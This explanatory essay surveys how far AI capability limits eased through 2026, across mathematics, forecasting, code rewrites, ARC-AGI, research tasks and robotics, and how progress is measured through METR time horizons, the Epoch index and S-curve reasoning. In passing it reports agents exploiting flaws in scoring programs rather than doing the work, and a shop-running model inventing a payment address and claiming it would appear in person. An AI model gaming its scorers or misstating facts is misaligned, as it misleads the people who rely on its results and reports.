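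The exact task matters because people tend to overstate a limit when they repeat it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems written by mathematicians, on which the best model scored about 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao said that the hardest of them would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". Little more than a month later, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, OpenAI's o3 model solved 25% of the set. That result does not refute Tao's prediction, because he was talking about the hardest problems, and a model can solve a quarter of the set without solving any of those.

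The model and the date are easier to check, but people still skip them. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a small shop that Anthropic let one of its models run for its staff in spring 2025. The model sometimes made up the address where customers should send payments. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and told one customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic repeated the experiment later that year with newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anyone who cites the earlier failures in December 2026 is describing a model nearly two years old.

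A model's performance can depend as much on the software around it, usually called a harness, as on the model itself. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open since the 1970s, yet it did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the harness. One changed setting let Sol keep its earlier reasoning as a game went on, and another let it condense its history when that grew too long. With both changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness.

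It also helps to know what each test counted as success. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real requests from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time, but less of it was usable than that figure suggests, because code that passed could still lack documentation, adequate tests of its own or a readable style. Scores can also be inflated if models saw the answers in training. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, because its problems come from public projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as the reason the company stopped reporting scores on it. An audit should therefore look for limits that only seem to have been overcome because scores were inflated, as well as for limits that nobody has retested.

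The last question is whether a system fails every time. Running a system again can't help if it never succeeds, but it can help if the system succeeds on a quarter of its attempts and a machine can recognise a correct answer. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Real attempts tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one without redoing the work, the extra attempts add almost nothing and the success rate stays at a quarter.

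### Mathematics

The limit on AI in research mathematics has weakened the most. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Before these results, an Epoch AI interviewer could still ask the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI would ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, in an interview titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

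djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI has only been good at finding counterexamples, where a computer can search through candidates until one disproves the conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives more information than most announcements about how many problems the model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it was given, none of which a human had solved. OpenAI spent little on each, very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result by the paper's estimate, so the remaining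 94% may include many problems that the model could solve with a larger budget.

OpenAI withdrew three of the proof manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this sort normal in frontier mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he had no doubt that some of the ideas would lead to one once people understood them. The results therefore matter a lot for forecasts whose definition of general AI mentions unsolved theorems, as Amodei's does, but so far only a little for forecasts whose definition is about economically valuable work. Because OpenAI supplied the problems, the results also don't test whether the AI can choose which question to ask or invent the theory needed to state a good one, which is a separate part of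 a mathematician's job.

### Forecasting

The limit on AI forecasting looked stable shortly before it gave way. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The score is zero when the two are equally accurate and negative when the bots are worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 and −17.7 in the next two quarters, and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus saw no clear trend. In the summer of 2025, a sceptic could fairly have said that a year of new models had not helped the bots.

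By the following spring, the gap between bots and professional forecasters had almost closed in a tournament where Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the next round, which ran questions from May to August. The professionals led that round by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, shows why the audit has to identify which system took part. *AI forecasting in 2026* follows the bots that Metaculus entered, which combined an ordinary commercial model with a news search service. They came 37th in summer 2025, 23rd that autumn and 33rd in spring 2026, around the middle or below among people who answered most of the questions. The spring bot ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by then an ageing model, so its rank did not measure what AI could do. In September 2026, AI systems took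 the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

The best AI systems and superforecasters are also close to parity on another test, ForecastBench, but this result needs caution. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by simply repeating that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. When both sides can lean on the market's price, a tie between them is little evidence of how well either forecasts without it.

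Still, the Metaculus results are hard to dismiss. Forecasting requires judgment about messy events, and the answer may not be known for months, so it falls between mathematical proof and ordinary office work. Developers can train bots on old questions with known outcomes, which may be how the bots improved. The tournaments don't test whether bots can decide which questions are worth forecasting or what to do about the answers.

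### Rewriting large programs

A common complaint about coding models was that they could write a function but could not keep a large program coherent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, to another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the move in 11 days. GitHub similarly rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer directed most of that work, with a team supporting him. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

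So size alone is no longer the obstacle. But a rewrite is about the most favourable kind of large project for agents, because the old program fully describes what the new one should do. When the agents are unsure, they can run both programs and compare the results. A team building a new product has no earlier version to compare it with, and its customers may not know what they want until they see it.

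### Puzzles that a system has not seen before

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test the efficient learning that he equates with intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, each with its own rule. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, as a test of whether agents can adapt on the fly to unfamiliar interactive environments. Each environment is a small game whose rules and goal the player has to work out by playing.

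*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of this year's contests, announced on 4 December. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. The winning ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%. All the winning programs can run offline, so they were not the largest commercial models running on unlimited budgets. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt a system to a problem while it is working on it. This gives some support to Gary Marcus's long-standing argument that neural networks need symbolic help, but it counts against the view that such help would take decades to add.

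The commercial models' scores depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for Astra with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The run cost about $26,000. With a different setup, called a Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, the figure OpenAI used in its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, also with an adapter. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing the model inside a larger agent system.

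The higher scores seem to be the fairer measure of what AI can do. A person playing these games remembers the last few minutes, so a harness that throws away a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that no human player has. Keeping the reasoning and condensing it are also general techniques, useful for any long task. If engineers had instead written hints about how such games tend to work, some of the intelligence in the score would be theirs. The lower scores are more useful to somebody who plans to use a model off the shelf without much engineering.

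Chollet's deeper objection partly stands, because his definition is about efficiency and $26,000 is a high price for playing puzzle games. But the claim that AI cannot handle unfamiliar problems at all no longer holds for problems of this size. The games also don't settle whether a model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, would have been closer to the charter's wording about economically valuable work, but EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra.

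### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, provides better evidence about ordinary professional work. It tracks the jobs that the company's researchers hand to coding agents and sorts them by how long a person would have needed.

| Length of task for a person | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
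| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimates, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could bias the success rate in either direction. The rate would rise if researchers learned what agents do well and delegated more of it, and fall if they trusted agents more and gave them harder tasks of the same length.

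The words "without human help" matter too. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, also showed improvement on long tasks, but The Rundown AI pointed out that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that the charts left out uncertain outcomes.

In October, doubling the length of the task lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points. This fits with Naam's much lower figure from OpenAI's internal data, a horizon of about 12 minutes at 80% reliability. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, agents must be failing at many short tasks too, so the horizon is short at 80% reliability and far longer at 50%. The slow decline also suggests that something other than length causes many of the failures.

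The kind of work clearly affects how often agents succeed. Between 1 August and 18 October, across tasks of all lengths, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI does well wherever a machine can check the answer. A machine can check whether serving code runs and measure how fast it is, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy seems more like a matter of judgment. The monitoring jobs may have been shorter, but the contrast is a reason not to treat checkability as the whole explanation.

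Agents that succeed 46% of the time can still save a researcher many hours. Suppose a researcher gives them ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour checking each result. The agents complete 4.6 tasks on average, which saves about 14 hours, and checking takes 5, so the researcher gains about 9 hours. At a 25% success rate, the gain falls to two and a half hours. OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents at least this much. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical. But being useful under supervision is a lower standard than "powerful AI", which has to work alone for days or weeks.

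### Judgment and open-ended work

The same researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", or plentiful output of little value. When interviewers asked where a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from, the researchers credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

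Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is easier than choosing the task. Claude also supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate, but lenient ratings are unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

Kapoor and colleagues' expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for them. Together with the interviews, this makes open-ended work the best-supported remaining limit on what AI can do at a computer. Agents can do a growing share of a project that somebody else has chosen, but they are still poor at judging whether the project was worth choosing or whether the result deserves attention. Almost all the evidence for this limit is opinion, which weakens the sceptics' case. Researchers can measure whether agents finish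 a task, but it may take years to learn whether a person or an agent is good at choosing problems, and nobody has a score for this skill that could show how quickly agents are catching up.

### Learning on the job

After six months in an office, a new employee knows which spreadsheet is wrong and which colleague to ask about it. A language model normally doesn't acquire such knowledge, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. It loses whatever it picks up during a task unless somebody saves it as text for the model to read next time. Musser lists the inability to keep learning among the objections to calling current systems AGI.

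Notes and condensed histories are the usual substitute, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that they can work very well within a single task. Remembering the first five levels of a game makes the sixth much easier. It is less clear that they would work as well over a whole career. Notes contain only what a model has put into words, and people learn plenty that they never put into words, such as how a good weld looks. A model can also read only so much text at once, and a year of work produces far more than that.

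Whether this matters for AGI depends on how well the substitute works over the years a job lasts, and the usual tests last only hours. Developers could also retrain a model regularly on records of its work, which is slower and more expensive than human learning but might be good enough. None of the main definitions of AGI mentions learning on the job, but fully automating labour would be difficult without it or an equivalent.

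### Physical work

AI can already do some physical tasks. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and driving was one of the occupations Grace and colleagues asked researchers about. General manual work is much further behind. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) won that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. Their winning score was 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

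There are good reasons for robots to improve more slowly than chatbots. The internet contains trillions of words but hardly any record of the forces a plumber's fingers apply. A program can cheaply attempt a proof thousands of times in parallel, but a real robot has to practise in real time and sometimes breaks things. Simulations are faster, but they are least accurate for soft, slippery and tangled objects, which are common in homes.

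The 26% is a year old, however, so it may not reflect what household robots can do today. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was slightly lower than that a year ago and is now above 90%. Robots' current abilities matter more under both survey definitions, which include physical work, than under the definition of "powerful AI", which does not.

### More code, but not many more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan summarised the findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The study could be evidence that AI produces a lot of low-value code, or that companies haven't learned how to use AI.

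Simple arithmetic shows that neither has to be true. Let c be the share of the effort behind a release that goes into writing code, and take the top figure, so that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. The effort per release falls to

(1 − c) + c / 2.8

A 30% rise in releases means that each takes 1 / 1.3, or about 77%, of the earlier effort, which gives c ≈ 0.36. So if writing code was originally a little over a third of the work, a 180% rise in coding would produce the 30% rise in releases that the researchers found, even if the code was good and the company was sensibly run. Instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%.

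This moves the question to the other two thirds, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with customers and getting approval to ship it. Part of the limit there is organisational, because a company that requires two people to read every change can't ship faster than they read. But part of it is a limit of the AI. An agent with good judgment could do much of the reviewing and some of the deciding, and the interviews at OpenAI suggest that agents don't yet have that judgment. Limited public demand for new apps may be a third cause of the weak downloads.

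One way to tell whether the organisation or the AI is the limit would be to watch teams that keep the same model for a year. If their releases keep rising as they change how they work, the organisation was holding them back, but if releases jump only when a better model arrives, the AI was. OpenAI has almost every motive to reorganise, and Naam found that there too, AI use per researcher has grown vastly more than the number of experiments. But experiments also need chips, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI either. The Demirer study is therefore poor evidence that AI has hit a ceiling. It is better evidence against the claim that AGI, in the charter's sense, is already in general use, because a system that outperformed people at most valuable work could take over most of the other two thirds as well.

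*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should measure a model's whole profile of abilities, since the same system can match experts at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. A rough profile for the end of 2026 follows.

| Limit | Latest evidence | Direction over the past year | Definition of AGI it bears on |
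|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems resolved in six months | Fallen for problems that people pose; choosing the problems is untested | "Powerful AI", which includes proving unsolved theorems |
| Forecasting | Statistical tie with professionals, summer 2026 | Fallen; the gap was 20 points in mid-2025 | The survey's machine intelligence definition, as one task among many |
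| Rewriting large programs | 535,000 lines in 11 days with one supervisor | Fallen where an old program serves as the model | OpenAI's charter |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2; up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Mostly fallen, from 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 | None directly; Chollet's definition of intelligence |
| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% finished unaided, October 2026 | Shrinking, from 23% in March | "Powerful AI"; OpenAI's charter |
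| Judgment in open-ended work | Complaints from OpenAI's researchers; expert reviewers rejected agents' papers | Probably shrinking, but nobody has a good measure | All four |
| Learning on the job | Notes work well within a task; little evidence over months | Shrinking within tasks, unclear beyond them | Full automation of labour; OpenAI's charter |
| Household physical work | 26% in simulation, late 2025 | Uncertain, because the figure is a year old | Both survey definitions; the charter in part |
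| Turning code into finished products | Coding up by as much as 180%, releases up 30% | Unclear, and partly a limit of organisations | OpenAI's charter |

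## Measuring whether progress has slowed

Most of the limits that AI had at the end of 2025 have since eased or disappeared, but that alone doesn't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. To find out, researchers need a measure that works on the models of 2019 as well as those of 2026. Few benchmarks qualify, because models tend to go from near zero to near perfect within a few years. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both cover a longer period.

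### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The January 2026 set contains 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a small classifier, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is the nth root of their product when there are n attempts. Times of one, two and four hours give two hours, so a single slow worker raises the result less than in an ordinary average.

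METR then gives a model the software it needs to act as an agent and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve relating success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and p is the agent's chance of success. More capable agents have a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds, p / (1 − p), equal 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

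The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve and imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length divides the agent's odds of success by nearly 1.8. GPT-5 would have had about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

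The time horizon is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. Because METR's contractors start each task without prior context, an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new freelancer than by someone who knows the project.

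### How far to trust the number

METR calculates error bars by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from its tasks and runs and refitting the curve. The bars are wide. METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. Estimates for the same models also changed when METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 that January. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

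The method is weakest on very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. A strong model also fails so few tasks that the results barely constrain where its success curve crosses 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

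The human times may also be biased, because they leave out people who tried and failed, and who might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects a bias in the other direction, because its contractors lack the background a professional would have for the same work and are probably slower. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

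In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, the doubling time of model horizons never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between a new model and an old one stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. Such an error could arise if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. Even so, the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

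Doublings may not represent equal improvements, though. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results of 26 systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and the models of early 2025, at about an hour, may have required little improvement. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which makes the later doublings more meaningful.

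### Composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index does without human times. Epoch AI combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. The technique, item response theory, also lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, each model has an ability θ and each test has a difficulty b and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

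A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

The formula also explains benchmark saturation, the point at which scores are so close to a test's maximum that it no longer registers improvement. A small gain in ability raises a score most when the score is 50%, and only about a ninth as much when it is 97%. Scores can therefore level off while models keep improving at the same rate, and faulty questions can make them level off well below 100%. An index handles this by relying more on harder tests as older ones saturate.

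The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the leading models gained about 17 or 18 points a year between those releases. Steady progress on the index appears as a straight line, as steady doubling does on METR's chart when the vertical axis is logarithmic, but the index has no doubling time. A score also doesn't translate into an amount of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

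### The trend in late 2026

In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated METR's doubling times in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). His estimates are now historical. More recently, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a figure from The Information.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Source |
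|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | about 210 days | Greenblatt, August 2025 |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | METR, January 2026 |
| 2024 only | about 185 days | Greenblatt, August 2025 |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | Greenblatt, August 2025 |
| From 2023 on | 165 days on the old tasks, 131 on the new | METR, January 2026 |
| From 2024 on | 109 days on the old tasks, 89 on the new | METR, January 2026 |
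| Latest trend | about 3.6 months, or 110 days | Faisal, November 2026 |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks. The latest figure, which followed that update, is that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the time horizon has grown 7.5-fold since Opus 4.5 appeared in late November 2025. That is nearly three doublings in a little over nine months, or one every 3.2 months. In January, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave about a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

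The difference between METR's 89 days in January and the 110 days in November does not establish that progress has begun to slow. METR's figure fell from 109 days to 89 in January mostly because METR changed the tasks and the selection of models. That drop was about as large as this difference, and METR has changed the tasks again.

According to Mowshowitz, the Epoch index also shows the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimated, which is evidence against a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

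A rough version of METR's calculation, using OpenAI's March and October success rates on the tasks its researchers delegate, can indicate whether the trend has reached ordinary work. Drawing a curve like METR's through the midpoints of the two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour bands gives the following horizons.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
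| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Two points give only a crude curve, but this difference would explain why Naam, who looks at 80% reliability, finds such slow growth inside OpenAI. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the messiness of real work may be holding back the 80% horizon.

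The calculation also suggests that Naam's highest estimate of the gap is too high. He compared OpenAI's 12 minutes with a benchmark figure of 26.7 hours, which he got by converting index scores into horizons. If the ratio of Astra's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is the same as GPT-5's, Astra's 80% horizon is about 7 hours, or 36 times OpenAI's figure. That is still a big gap, but it is close to Naam's lower estimate of 33 times.

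METR has also begun to test judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are the first measurements, so they don't show whether judgment is improving quickly or hardly at all.

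### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Few things grow exponentially for long. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The standard version is the logistic curve:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the moment when the curve reaches half of L. Long before t₀ the second term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the curve almost coincides with the exponential

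E(t) = L e^(k(t − t₀))

Dividing one by the other gives f / E = 1 / (1 + E/L). The proportion by which the S-curve falls short of the exponential is therefore

1 − f/E = (E/L) / (1 + E/L) = f/L

The shortfall equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The growth rate falls by the same fraction, from k to k(1 − f/L), which lengthens the doubling time.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Doubling time compared with the start |
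|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 times as long |
| 25% | 25% | 1.3 times as long |
| 50% | 50% | twice as long |
| 90% | 90% | 10 times as long |

If a measure could be wrong by a factor of two, a shortfall of less than 50% from an exponential trend is within its error. On an S-curve, the shortfall doesn't reach 50% until progress is about halfway to its ceiling, when only one more doubling is left. METR's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models are at least that uncertain.

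Suppose that Astra's 40 hours is a tenth of some ceiling, which would then be 400 hours, or ten work weeks. Growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it would take about as long as 3.2 of the early doublings. At the present pace that is eleven months, so the horizon would pass 200 hours around August 2027. Until then, a single measurement of this quality would not show the slowdown. We cannot tell from METR's current data whether growth is on this path or has no ceiling.

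Averaging the results of four models released at about the same time would reduce a factor-of-two error to a factor of about 1.4 if their errors were independent, and the slowdown would then be detectable at 29% of the ceiling. Tracking whether the doubling time is lengthening can also give an earlier warning, because errors that affect every model equally cancel out. Neither method removes errors that grow with task length, which are the most likely kind when the times for most of the longest tasks are estimates.

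The same mathematics makes it risky to announce a ceiling early. METR declines to fit a logistic curve because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data and projected a plateau in the near future. That same month, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The estimate was noisy, but according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer written soon afterwards, it still seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth. Astra's time horizon is about a work week, so the projected plateau has not yet appeared.

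### False signs of a plateau

Saturation can affect the measures people use to check for it. METR's chart stopped in May 2026 with Claude Mythos and wasn't updated until November. A reader in October would have seen no improvement for five months, because METR had run out of tasks that were hard enough.

Gaps between releases have a similar effect. Capability inside a company may rise smoothly while its public record rises in steps. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a company releases a model every six, its public record stays flat for half a year and then jumps about threefold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) noted that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had led the capabilities index for longer than any other model. Progress on the index sped up shortly after that flat stretch. A trend fitted across several companies' releases is much less sensitive to such gaps, and a sceptic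 should wait until a new model is clearly overdue before concluding that progress has slowed.

A product's name can also lead people to make the wrong comparison. Many people expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, but they compared it with whatever they had used the month before. By then OpenAI had released much of the improvement under other names, such as o1 and o3. On METR's revised figures, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months.

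Ordinary users may also miss real gains. Chatbots already wrote recipes and polite emails well in 2024, and a model that can now do a week of programming will write roughly the same email. People who use chatbots only for such tasks can judge how much AI has improved for them, but their impression is poor evidence about AGI because the leading models have improved most at work that few people give them.

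### False signs of progress

Scores can rise because developers train on test questions or similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's test set had very few tasks of some lengths. Only six took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. METR's collaborators had published descriptions of many tasks, so a company that trained heavily on such contests could have raised its models' horizon without improving them much at anything else. To guard against this, evaluators can check whether a gain also shows up on tests the developer didn't know about.

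The effect of bigger budgets is harder to judge. An agent that can write more, use more tools and try again will usually score higher, so a rising trend may partly reflect rising spending on each task. In WeirdML, one of Epoch AI's measures, a model gets five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine learning problems, with no external tools. Progress on WeirdML shows no acceleration, unlike progress on less restricted tests, which hints that bigger budgets explain some of the acceleration elsewhere. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration, and developers may not have trained for that setting. Gains from bigger budgets still count as evidence of what AI can do, but extrapolating the trend requires knowing whether budgets can keep growing.

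Selective reporting can make a trend look better than it is in at least two ways. Companies choose which results to announce, and charts that show only record-holders favour lucky models. When several models are equally good, random error pushes one of them to the top, and the trend line runs through that one. METR tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for bias from lucky record-holders by repeating its analysis on all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and its main conclusions held.

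### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their largest new models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that "there is no wall".

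This evidence was stronger than the evidence for most claims of a plateau, because it came from people close to the work and three competing companies had apparently met the same difficulty. That suggested the problem lay more in the method than in one company's mistakes. In February 2025 OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, numbering it half a version above GPT-4.

But the reports concerned one stage of development. Two months earlier, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to make that working more useful. In December OpenAI announced o3, the reasoning model that made the sudden jump on FrontierMath.

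The dispute revived in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes beat the record of 1 hour 50 minutes set by xAI's Grok 4, but many people had expected more. At 80% reliability, the record rose only from 20 minutes to 25. One commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the rapid growth forecast in *AI 2027*, and expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year. Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, though perhaps only because of a one-time jump with o3. He moved his own forecast later and expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

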